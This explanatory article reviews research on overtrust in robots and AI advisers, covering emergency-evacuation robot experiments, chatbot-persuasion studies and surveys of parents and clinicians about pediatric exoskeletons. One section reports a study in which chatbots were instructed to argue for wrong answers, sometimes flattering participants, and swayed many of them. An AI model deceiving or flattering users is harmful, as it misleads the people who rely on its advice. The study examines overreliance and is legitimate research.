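# Preventing overtrust in robots and computers: understanding limits and heeding warnings

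## What does it mean to trust a machine too much?

People overtrust a machine when they trust it to do more than it can, and so accept a risk they have misjudged. Researchers first studied overtrust in cockpits and factories, where crews who relied too heavily on automatic controls could miss a failure. It also arises with robots that people wear or work beside, and with AI systems that give advice.

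Children in rehabilitation may wear a powered exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves their limbs or helps them move. Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots*, give the example of parents who let their child climb a jungle gym in an exoskeleton because they expect it to protect the child from a fall. The device has no such function. The parents need not be reckless. They may have seen the exoskeleton hold their child upright, which makes it easy to assume that it will also catch her.

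Exoskeletons are one kind of rehabilitation robot, which helps a person regain or replace movement. Other kinds include gait trainers, which guide the legs through walking motions, and robotic supports that exercise the arm, hand or ankle, sometimes while the patient plays a virtual reality game. Humanoid robots can also coach patients through exercises. The users include adults recovering from a stroke or spinal cord injury and children with conditions such as cerebral palsy. Patients use some exoskeletons only in the clinic and take others home. In 2018 the fastest exoskeleton, the ReWalk, moved its wearer at 0.7 metres per second, about half of ordinary walking speed, and another maker, Ekso Bionics, warned customers that its devices were not for sports or stairs. According to Borenstein and colleagues, the best devices of that time gave only limited help with slow walking under controlled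 conditions, which is far less than a wearer would need on a climbing frame.

### Trust and reliance

Much of the research starts from a definition in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by two engineers, Lee and See. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine, so a person who trusts a machine expects it to do what they need in a situation where they could come to harm if it does not.

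Reliance is acting on what a machine does or says, such as by stepping onto the stairs, taking the suggested route or accepting the diagnosis. Earlier writers had used "trust" for a belief, an attitude, an intention or an act, and Lee and See separated these using a scheme from social psychology. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so many things can keep trust from leading to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

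"Trust" may not be the right word here. Between people, trust rests heavily on loyalty and goodwill, and a machine has neither. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) point out in *The Development of Overtrust* that a person who knows someone trusts them feels they must not disappoint, while an artefact has no such feeling. Lee and See describe an experiment that suggests this difference affects behaviour. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump to either an automatic controller or what they took for another operator, though both were the same controller. Their willingness to delegate depended partly on how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared, but only when they thought they were dealing with a human.

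Those who keep the word "trust" reply that people treat robots much as they treat one another. People talk to robots as if the robots understood, feel sorry for a robot when someone punishes it, and try to keep robots from getting hurt. The pump experiment also supports the objection less than it first seems to, because participants' trust was more closely tied to their decision to delegate when the partner was a machine. The objection is right that machines lack intentions, but Lee and See's definition describes the user's state of mind and doesn't require the device to have any.

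### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the machine's actual ability in a given situation. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with the machine's ability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches ability along the diagonal. Overtrust is the area above the diagonal, where trust exceeds what the machine can do. Undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is the area below it, where trust falls short of the machine's ability and the person refuses useful help.

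The matching terms for behaviour are older. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of automation "disuse". The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused automation when they did not intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. A patient who leaves a helpful exoskeleton in the cupboard similarly loses its benefit.

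A person's trust in a machine can be about right overall and still be wrong in the situations that matter. Lee and See therefore add the concept of specificity. Trust has high functional specificity when it matches how well the machine performs each function, and high temporal specificity when it changes as the machine's abilities change from moment to moment. The parents at the jungle gym lack functional specificity because they trust the exoskeleton as a whole, when it may deserve their trust for walking on a level floor but does not for climbing. A user who walks as confidently on a wet floor as on a dry one may lack temporal specificity.

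Lee and See were writing chiefly about industrial automation, where overtrust might halt an assembly line but would seldom injure the person at fault. Robots can hurt people, so Borenstein and colleagues, who also surveyed parents of children with movement disabilities, put risk into the definition. On their account a person overtrusts a robot in either of two ways:

- The person accepts a risk because they believe that the robot can do something it cannot, as at the jungle gym.
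- The person accepts too much risk because they expect the robot to reduce it, like a patient who overexerts himself because the device seems to have restored an ability he had lost.

These cases probably need different remedies. Telling the parents plainly that the exoskeleton does not catch falls would correct their mistake, if they believed it. The patient may already know exactly what his device does and still push too hard.

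Overtrust has no settled definition. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, reports on a 2020 workshop where lawyers, philosophers, engineers and social scientists struggled to state necessary and sufficient conditions for it. They did agree that, at its core, overtrust means expecting more of a system than its actual constraints allow.

### Automation bias and complacency

Overtrust is often discussed alongside automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system when other information contradicts it. Complacency is failing to check a machine because it has usually worked. For example, an exoskeleton user shows automation bias if she feels herself tipping but keeps walking because the status display reads normal. A therapist who stops checking that display after forty uneventful sessions is complacent.

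Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap, with attention central to both. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the machine for their attention. Automation bias led people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) or to miss something because the machine did not flag it (errors of omission). Errors of omission look very much like complacency from the outside. Both problems affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

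A person who overtrusts a machine, as Aroyo and colleagues put it, actively assumes that it can do more than it can. This differs from complacency, because a complacent person may have no view about the machine's abilities at all.

### How researchers measure overtrust

In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) sort the existing ways of measuring trust into self-report, behavioural and physiological methods. Self-report is the most common. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), for instance, participants rate four statements, such as "I can trust the robot system", from 1 to 7, and their average rating is their trust score. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) instead used one questionnaire on which people estimate what percentage of the time the robot was reliable, and another on which they report whether its movements made them uneasy.

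A score of 6 out of 7 can reveal overtrust only when compared with some measure of what the robot can do. The percentage question comes closest to allowing this comparison, because someone who answers 95% about a robot that works 80% of the time has overestimated it.

Behavioural measures record what people do with a machine whose quality the experimenter controls. Common measures are how often users agree with the machine and how often they switch to its answer after first giving a different one. These measures are hard to interpret. Ullrich and colleagues treated a participant's decision to depend on a pet-feeding robot as a sign of trust, but conceded that habit and other factors can also affect such decisions. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* makes the more general point that two people can rely on a machine in the same way even if only one of them thinks highly of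 it.

People's ratings of their trust in a machine often don't match how much they rely on it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. Lee and See cite an older result in which the relationship was reversed. When a machine's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

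*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people also rely on machines for reasons other than trust, such as saving time or reducing their workload. In the interview study *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted their human instructors more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because social barriers kept them from approaching the instructors. A questionnaire that measured only trust would have wrongly suggested that they relied more on their instructors.

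The behaviour matters more for safety, because stepping onto the stairs leads to the fall. The attitude still matters for choosing a remedy, because better information may help a user who overestimates the device but will do little for one who knows its limits and is in a hurry.

### Counting the errors in each direction

An invented example shows what a careful behavioural measure adds. A device gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. Its user follows 78 of the 80 right answers and 17 of the 20 wrong ones.

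| | User follows | User refuses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right (80 cases) | 78 | 2 | 2.5% under-reliance |
| Advice wrong (20 cases) | 17 | 3 | 85% over-reliance |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, defines over-reliance as following wrong advice and under-reliance as refusing right advice. This user follows nearly all advice, right or wrong, and can barely tell the two apart. Yet she might rate her trust in the device at 6 out of 7, which sounds reasonable for something that is right four times in five.

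Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. If each case has only two possible answers, she is right 81 times (78 plus 3), slightly better than the device alone. A second user who follows 65 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones is also right 81 times, but his over-reliance is 20% and his under-reliance about 19%. The two users need quite different help even though they are equally accurate.

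Even the 85% figure can overstate the device's influence, because the user might have made some of those mistakes without it. For that reason, 20 of the 22 studies had participants answer first, then see the advice, then decide again. Suppose the user in the example had already chosen the wrong answer in 12 of the 20 cases where the advice was wrong. In the other 8, she began with the right answer, kept it 3 times and gave it up 5 times, so she switched from right to wrong after seeing the advice in only 5 of her 17 mistakes. Researchers call the share of right answers she kept, 3 in 8, her relative self-reliance. The corresponding measure for good advice, relative AI reliance, is the share of her initial mistakes that she corrects when the device offers the right answer.

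These figures come mostly from settings unlike a rehabilitation ward. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, and seven used simulated AI. The measures also suit advice better than movement, because people don't record an initial answer before putting weight on a robotic leg.

All of them depend on someone knowing the right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied the idea of calibration far beyond the cases where someone does. They imagine a hiker in fog with a storm approaching, whose app correctly identifies the shorter of two paths. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. He was right to trust the app, but he may still have decided badly, because waiting or turning back might have been wiser than taking either path. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration works when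 the options and outcomes are known. An engineer can test whether an exoskeleton can stop a fall, for example, but someone who asks an AI assistant whether to change careers has no known right answer to compare with the reply.

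## How readily do people follow a machine that is wrong?

People sometimes follow a machine they have just watched fail, and sometimes abandon one after a single mistake. One group of researchers found both results with nearly the same robot. The outcome seems to depend mainly on whether people can see another option, how sure they are of their own judgement, and whether anyone confirms that the machine was wrong.

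### The staged fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether people would take directions in an emergency from a robot that had guided them badly before. The volunteers, mostly college students, did not know the study's purpose. A brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side led each of them to a conference room, while a hidden researcher steered it. It guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment well and the other half badly, for example by entering the wrong room and circling twice.

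In the conference room the volunteers shut the door, filled in a survey and read an article while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, Georgia Tech's announcement of the study, reports that they had come in by a different doorway, which had exit signs.

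The researchers also ran smaller trials with other kinds of failure. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter apologised that it was "broken again" and gave the volunteer directions instead. *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) reports that some of these volunteers still followed the robot once the smoke appeared. In another trial, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. The Daily Dot reported that two of the six people who faced this choice went into the room and two stayed beside the robot. Errors during the emergency were the only thing the researchers found that stopped people from following the robot, and they did not stop everyone.

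*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that 40 of the 42 people across all the trials followed the robot or stood by it, including all 13 who had seen it guide well and 27 of the 29 who had seen it fail. Robinette had earlier given a slightly different count to R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), in which 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. Because the groups are small, the true share who would refuse could be as high as one in five, even though all 13 people in the main experiment who had seen the robot err still followed it.

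Most participants said afterwards that they followed the robot because it knew more than they did, or because nobody would or could have programmed it to lead people astray. When the researchers asked whether they had trusted it, 81% said that following it meant they had. Wagner and colleagues are wary of that answer because participants may have inferred their trust from what they had just done.

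### The opposite result on a screen

The researchers had expected people to refuse, because participants in their virtual studies had refused. For *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner recruited people online to follow a simulated robot through a virtual office to a meeting room. They then read that a fire alarm was sounding and that they would not survive unless they got out quickly. In the emergency, 71% followed the robot if it had led them directly to the meeting room, but only 24% did if it had taken a detour around another room. Most of those who refused went to a nearby exit with a standard sign.

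Robinette, Howard and Wagner found the same pattern in a virtual maze in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017). Participants decided before each of two rounds whether to use a robot guide. Their self-reported trust fell by 53% when the robot had guided them badly, and it correlated strongly with their decisions to use the robot (0.745, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

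How much people turned away from the robot after a failure also depended on the stakes. The share who chose it fell by 50% in a version where their character had to escape in time to survive, but by only 30% in one where they stood to lose a cash bonus of up to a dollar. Some people in the bonus version no longer trusted the robot but kept using it because they thought it was better than no guidance.

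People also have to recognise a failure before they can react to it. In pilot tests for the maze, some participants spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others watched a robot run into a wall repeatedly without realising it had failed. The researchers dropped these failures from the final experiments, so the virtual results show how people respond to mistakes that are easy to spot.

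### Why the real building was different

Wagner and colleagues had a theory that predicted the virtual results, but the staged fire contradicted it. The theory holds that a person deciding whether to follow a robot estimates the risk, which is the loss they would suffer from bad guidance multiplied by the probability of getting it, and follows if they can tolerate that risk. Seeing the robot go wrong should raise the probability, and with it the risk, so the theory predicts that people will refuse to follow.

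One possible explanation is that the theory applies only to people who know they have a choice. Many participants in the fire did not notice the exit sign and looked almost entirely at the robot. Wagner and colleagues suggest that stress may narrow attention to the most obvious route. They accept that these people may not have been trusting the robot, because they never compared it with another option. The distinction hardly matters for safety, since someone who overlooks the exit is in as much danger as someone who rejects it.

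A later virtual study supports the idea that alternatives matter. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner tested 480 people in a virtual office where no exit was in sight when the alarm went off. In some versions, a simulated crowd ran in the opposite direction from the robot. The table gives the share of participants who followed a robot that led the way.

| | Robot had made no mistake | Robot had taken a roundabout route |
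|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | 12% |

When there was no crowd, the robot's earlier mistake made little difference to how many people followed it, and with about 60 people in each group, that difference could have been chance. When people could follow a crowd instead, most of the robot's remaining followers abandoned it if it had made a mistake earlier.

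The robot's physical presence may also have made people more likely to follow it. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the rubbish when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it told them over a video link. Nayyar and Wagner's results are consistent with this. Only 27% of their participants followed simulated robots that stood still and pointed, even when the robots had made no mistake and there was no crowd. Nearly everyone followed the physical robot in the staged fire, which also directed people by pointing.

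### Obedience and the feeling of safety

The volunteers in the fire experiment may have been doing only what they thought the experimenters wanted, or may have known they were safe, since ethical rules kept the researchers from putting anyone in real danger. Several volunteers thought the smoke was part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled it but didn't feel in immediate danger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other possible explanations from the 2016 paper. Young students may be unusually trusting of technology, and some volunteers may have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought they had to in order to finish the experiment.

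Obedience does not easily explain why people followed the "broken" robot, because the experimenter had told them that it did not work. Feeling safe cannot fully explain why people follow a faulty robot either, since participants in the virtual studies were in no danger and most of them still refused to follow a robot that had erred. But they had also been told that they could take any path and that their pay did not depend on which one they chose, which removed a pressure the volunteers in the building may have felt.

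Volunteers followed the robot whether or not they said the experiment had seemed realistic, so disbelief in the fire probably wasn't the main reason they followed it. Still, the experiment is much better evidence of what people do when a robot directs them through a smoky corridor than of what they would do if they thought they might die there.

In a university lecture, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) again reported that people tend to rely on robots when they should not. All these evacuation studies come from the same circle of researchers, so work by others is a useful check.

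Booth and colleagues placed a robot outside the locked doors of a student dormitory, where it asked passers-by to let it in. The passers-by did not know this was an experiment. Wagner and colleagues report that groups let the robot in about 70% of the time. When it posed as a food delivery robot, people on their own did so about 80% of the time. Of the 15 people who thought it might be a bomb threat, 13 let it in.

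The experiment weakens the objection about obedience, because these people had no experimenter to please. But the 13 suspected the robot and still did as it asked, perhaps because refusing felt awkward and a bomb seemed unlikely, so the experiment doesn't show that they trusted it too much.

### AI advisers that are always wrong

People rarely encounter an evacuation robot more than once, but they consult AI assistants repeatedly and could learn how reliable the assistants are. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do learn this, in four experiments with just over 1,000 participants.

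Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. Depending on the group, that answer was correct in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. In the fifth, the chatbot always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

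The table shows how many participants chose the chatbot's answer at the end of the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, this conversation was about a question the participant felt unsure about, and the chatbot argued for the right answer about half the time. The third experiment used the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the chatbot always argued for a wrong answer.

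| Participant's own answer | Feedback | Chatbot right four times before | Chatbot wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

When people received feedback, they relied much less on a chatbot that had been wrong. The chatbot's record made no detectable difference to how readily people followed it without feedback, since the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance.

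Feedback did not eliminate overreliance, however. Among unsure participants who had learned that a chatbot was wrong four times out of four, 61% still took its advice. They did so even though that group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average.

Among participants who were right and confident, 67% dropped their answer in favor of the chatbot's when they had seen confirmation that it did well on other questions. Without that confirmation, 38% did. Feedback brought people's trust closer to the chatbot's past accuracy, but it also made them more likely to follow a reliable adviser's first mistake. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked temporal specificity, meaning it did not adjust as the chatbot's reliability changed from moment to moment.

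The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, who were other participants arguing for answers the researchers had assigned. Across all the conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65%. Better arguments, rather than more faith in machines, may account for much of this gap. The AI's messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. The researchers didn't tell people which kind of adviser they had. Although 94% of those with an AI recognised it, those with a human could only guess, and people who mistook the human for an AI were about as easy to persuade as those who did not.

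The participants had no financial reason to get the answers right, and those in the first three experiments were undergraduates at one American university. The chatbots ran on GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which newer models have replaced. They also lied because they were instructed to, and Jones and colleagues think that an AI that errs by accident might be even more persuasive.

### What makes people follow

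Many people seem to assume that a machine knows more than they do. Participants in the staged fire said they had assumed this about the robot, and the researchers suspected that it had become an authority figure under time pressure. In all four of their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the less confident people were in their own answer, the more easily the adviser changed it. People who rated themselves as experts in a subject were just as easily swayed, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly less so.

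A good record also increases reliance, even without conversation. Jones and colleagues gave some participants only a one-line hint from an AI, with no reasons. When these participants received feedback, 25% followed a wrong hint from a source that had been right before, and 6% followed one from a source that had been wrong. People also rely on machines whose record they have not seen. In Robinette's early virtual studies, about 70% of people followed an emergency robot they had not seen before. Participants who disagreed with the AI adviser in their first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time, and Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors.

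Aroyo and colleagues argue that robots with human-like features invite a kind of trust that a robot arm in a car factory does not. These experiments offer only indirect evidence for this. In the third experiment, a chatbot that could hold a conversation persuaded 42% of participants, while the one-line hint persuaded 17%, but the chatbot also gave reasons, which may explain some of the difference. The odds of persuading a participant were about two and a half times as high when the chatbot flattered them in its opening message, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they could not establish that it caused the difference.

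An apology can lead people to rely on a machine again even if the machine has not improved. In the virtual office, Robinette and colleagues tested messages shown in a speech bubble by the robot that had taken a detour. An apology or a promise to do better had no significant effect if it appeared straight after the detour. If it appeared during the emergency, people followed the robot about as often as one that had made no mistake. The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises, because early and late apologies did not differ significantly. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect, so the words seem to have mattered.

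The message "This exit is closer" also worked. The exit was about as far away as the marked one, but participants did not check. This warns designers that a polite message at the right moment can make people trust a faulty machine again.

The evidence is strongest for missing feedback, because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned whether people received feedback in their third experiment. People without feedback could still partly tell true claims from false ones. When they initially disagreed with the chatbot during the first four conversations, they accepted 81% of its true claims but only 48% of its false ones. Yet rejecting false claims did not make them more sceptical of the chatbot in the final conversation. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

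Even people who learned of every error could not tell why the chatbot was wrong. They thought it was about equally likely that it had made mistakes or that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

### Algorithm aversion

Other research has found people trusting computers less than they should. Jones and colleagues trace the term for this, "algorithm aversion", to 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues. Trusting a computer's advice too readily is known as "algorithm appreciation", after 2019 work by Logg and colleagues.

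Both patterns can appear in one experiment. When Jones and colleagues compared human and AI advisers, all the participants received feedback. In the final conversation, 90% sided with an AI that had been right every time, but only 55% with one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance. Errors reduced the AI's influence far more than the humans'. People may expect a machine to behave consistently and so give more weight to its record. Or the human advisers may have explained even their correct answers too badly to get much credit for them. Yet the AI that had been wrong half the time still persuaded people about as often as the human who had always been right.

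The experiments suggest that people stop following a machine when its error is plain and they have something else to rely on, such as a marked exit, a crowd or an answer they feel sure of. They tend to keep following it when they are unsure or hurried, or when nobody confirms the error. No single experiment varied all of these conditions, and the staged fire doesn't fit the pattern well, because most people there recognised the robot's earlier mistake. A patient learning to walk in an exoskeleton may often be unsure whether to trust it, with little experience of the device and no easy way to tell whether a bad step was the machine's fault or their own.

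Abandoning a machine after it errs is undertrust only when the machine would still have been the better choice. In the virtual maze, a robot that guided people badly in the first round always did so again in the second, so those who stopped following it were right. In the virtual office, people who refused to follow the robot were no worse off, because the marked exit was about as close.

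## What do families and clinicians expect of a rehabilitation robot?

A family may use an exoskeleton for months and has strong reasons to hope it works, whereas most people in the evacuation and chatbot experiments encountered a machine briefly and had little at stake. In one survey of parents and clinicians, the parents trusted a child wearing an exoskeleton more than the clinicians did. Many parents also expected their child to try things that exoskeletons could not do. These results are weaker evidence of overtrust than the headline figures suggest.

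### The survey of parents

In January 2017 Borenstein and colleagues surveyed 97 parents who had at least one child with a disability affecting movement, muscle control or balance. The children's average age was just under nine. The researchers asked the parents how much they would trust their child to handle a risky situation, such as climbing stairs, while wearing an exoskeleton. About 53% would typically trust the child, 9% would trust the child completely, 22% would trust the child with some concern, and the remaining 16% were somewhat or very concerned.

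The parents also ticked the activities they thought their child would try in an exoskeleton. Walking received 83 ticks, running 59, climbing 27 and jumping 16. Running, climbing and jumping, which made up 102 of the 185 ticks, were activities that exoskeletons did not support or that would have put the child at serious risk.

Borenstein and colleagues conclude that most parents would trust their child despite knowing the child might attempt something dangerous. However, they do not report how many parents gave both answers. About 60 of the 97 parents trusted their child and 59 expected the child to run, so as few as 22 may have given both answers.

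Expecting a child to run is also different from believing that the exoskeleton makes running safe. One parent feared that the device "would give her false confidence" and that the girl would fall while running or climbing. That parent did not tick any box for overtrust and seems to have understood the danger well.

The trust question has a similar weakness because it asked about the child, not the device. Borenstein and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the answers show how parents see the child and machine together. In a later analysis, the researchers found that parents who considered their child less adventurous trusted the child slightly more, so some parents may have been judging their child's temperament rather than the exoskeleton.

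The sample was also unusual. The researchers recruited parents through Facebook groups over two days and could not rule out that someone answered twice. Nearly three-quarters of the parents were men, and about two-thirds had a master's or other advanced degree. Three-quarters said their child had already used an exoskeleton, a surprisingly high share for such expensive equipment. Some may have been thinking of an ordinary brace, although the survey linked to a picture of an exoskeleton.

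Finally, nobody observed how these parents behaved. A parent who expresses trust in a questionnaire may still hold on to the child at the foot of a staircase. The 62% figure is a reason to study overtrust in families, but it does not measure how many parents overtrust exoskeletons.

### Why clinicians were more worried

Late in 2017 the same group put similar questions to 78 clinicians who treated children with movement disabilities. Only about 8% trusted a child to use an exoskeleton safely outside the clinic without reporting any concern. Another 35% trusted the child but had some concern, and 57% were somewhat or very concerned. On a five-point scale, parents averaged 3.5 and clinicians 2.4.

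The two groups answered different questions, however. Parents thought about their own child, whom they might know to be careful, while clinicians thought about children in general. This could have made the parents look more trusting than they were. But only the parents' question mentioned a risky situation, which could have had the opposite effect.

Clinicians were also more likely to expect dangerous behaviour. About 62% thought a child would try to climb, compared with 28% of parents, and 46% expected jumping, compared with 16%. The more worried group therefore ticked more of the risky activities, which is a good reason not to treat the parents' 102 ticks as a measure of overtrust.

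The clinicians answered one question about the device itself, but only by guessing what others thought. About 64% thought parents would trust an exoskeleton to keep a child safe, and 41% thought healthcare providers would.

Parents whose child had used an exoskeleton reported higher trust than other parents, averaging 3.8 out of 5 compared with 2.8. Clinicians who worked with children using exoskeletons averaged 2.5, compared with 2.3 for other clinicians, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 20 clinicians had this experience, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

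There are several possible reasons for the difference among parents:

- They may have learned what their child could safely do, in which case their higher trust was justified.
- They may have seen the exoskeleton only on a flat floor with a therapist beside it, and assumed that it would work as well elsewhere.
- Parents who already trusted the technology may have been more likely to seek it out.

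The survey cannot separate these explanations, because the researchers measured trust only once and did not decide which families used an exoskeleton.

Other clinicians have been just as cautious about robots that move by themselves. Helmi, Sloane and colleagues interviewed 11 clinicians in 2022 for *Clinician Perspectives on Autonomy and Trust in Robots for Pediatric Interventions*. Eight of the clinicians had never worked with a robot. Five would trust a robot they controlled remotely, and only two would trust a fully autonomous one. One physical therapist distrusted even the remote-controlled robot, partly because the therapist might tell it to do "something dumb". All 11 would feel more comfortable with a parent in the room.

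This kind of caution can be a mistake. Several of these clinicians said they did not know what robots could do, so some may have undertrusted machines that would have helped their patients.

### Whom to alert, and how

Parents disagreed about who should be alerted first if a child in an exoskeleton got into a risky situation. About 48% wanted the alert themselves, 7% chose the child's other parent and 41% chose the child. Clinicians favored parents more strongly, with 72% choosing a parent or guardian and 17% choosing the child.

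| Preferred response | Parents | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 32% | 29% |
| Visual signal | 34% | 0% |
| Vibration | 14% | 9% |
| Slow down | 6% | 5% |
| Stop working | 14% | 36% |

Outside these categories, about 5% of clinicians wanted a combination of signals, and 12% wrote that the device should let people adapt its alerts to the child. Clinicians see children with many different disabilities, which may be why some resisted choosing one signal for everyone. Parents could choose what they thought would suit their own child, which may partly explain why a third of them picked a visual signal when no clinician did.

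Clinicians most often chose to have the exoskeleton stop, but that isn't always safe. Borenstein and colleagues point out that a child could suffer serious harm if it stopped while the child was trying to climb. These preferences are useful for deciding which alerts to test, but neither survey tested whether a child would notice an alert or respond to it correctly.

Of the parents, 46% preferred to receive alerts by phone call or text message, 30% by a sound from the robot, 16% by a visual signal and 8% by a message from the healthcare provider. A phone call or text is most useful to a parent who is somewhere else, so some of these parents may have imagined leaving the child alone with the exoskeleton, even though makers of today's home exoskeletons for adults require a trained companion.

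### What adults and other families hope for

Newer surveys suggest that people can like the idea of an exoskeleton while knowing very little about it. In *Patient and clinician perceptions, expectations, and usability of ankle exoskeletons*, Gomez-Vargas, Uchenna and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 adults with foot drop (difficulty lifting the front of the foot) and 16 clinicians. About 70% of the patients had not heard of exoskeletons, and 81% had no understanding of how they work.

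Clinicians knew much more about exoskeletons than families did, but the two groups' attitudes did not differ significantly. Both were generally positive about the devices' potential to improve mobility and independence, but worried about comfort, appearance, skin irritation and cost. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a real difference in attitudes. The researchers also showed everyone videos that emphasised the benefits of exoskeletons, which may have made later answers more favourable.

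*Acceptability of Overground Wearable Powered Exoskeletons for People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025) reports interviews with 14 adults who had trained in an exoskeleton. Half had hoped to walk again afterwards, while some had deliberately expected nothing, to avoid disappointment. The hope of walking again is about what the training will do for the body, so someone could have it and still know exactly when the device might fall.

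The hope may be more realistic for some injuries than for others. Previnaire, Baillet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective safety evaluation of the atalante exoskeleton in a clinical setting*, followed 33 patients with high spinal cord injuries. Walking scores improved in 9 of the 11 patients who had kept some movement below the injury, but did not change in any of the 22 who had none. The study had no comparison group, and five of the nine who improved were within six months of their injury, so they might have improved without the exoskeleton.

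*Defining the user needs for an assistive pediatric hand exoskeleton* (Bressi, Taffoni and Zollo, 2026) reports an Italian survey of 43 parents of children with impaired arms or hands. About 76% were interested in a hand exoskeleton, mainly to help with dressing, hygiene and eating, which are more everyday goals than the running and climbing in the 2017 survey. They cared about trust as well as weight, comfort and appearance. Because a hand exoskeleton can't make a child fall down the stairs, we can learn little from their answers about the risks parents would accept with a walking device.

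### What exoskeletons can do now

Some of the limits that applied in 2017 no longer hold. The 2016 US clearance for the ReWalk (copy hosted by Innolitics) states that the device was "not intended for sports or stair climbing". In March 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2023) cleared the ReWalk P6.0 for stairs and curbs. The hardware had not changed. The maker enabled a stair function that it had disabled in the American version. European users had been able to climb stairs with the device since 2015.

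The company supported its application with data from 47 European users who had safely climbed a total of 18,038 stairs. On average, each had used the stair function for 26 months and climbed 383 stairs, or only about 15 a month.

A person who learned in 2022 that the ReWalk could not climb stairs would now undertrust it. People could also overtrust a newer exoskeleton, because newer models do not necessarily do more. The FDA cleared the Eve, a self-balancing exoskeleton for home use, on 3 August 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). Its wearer needs no crutches but cannot use it on stairs or ramps. The table compares it with the ReWalk 7, which the FDA (2025) cleared in March 2025, and the Atalante X, which the FDA (2025) approved for wider clinical use in October 2025.

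| Device | Where adults may use it | Stairs | Who must be present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWalk 7 | At home and outdoors, including mild slopes | Yes | Trained companion |
| Atalante X | In rehabilitation institutions | No | Trained operator |
| Eve | On level floors at home and on adjoining patios or terraces | No | Trained companion within arm's reach |

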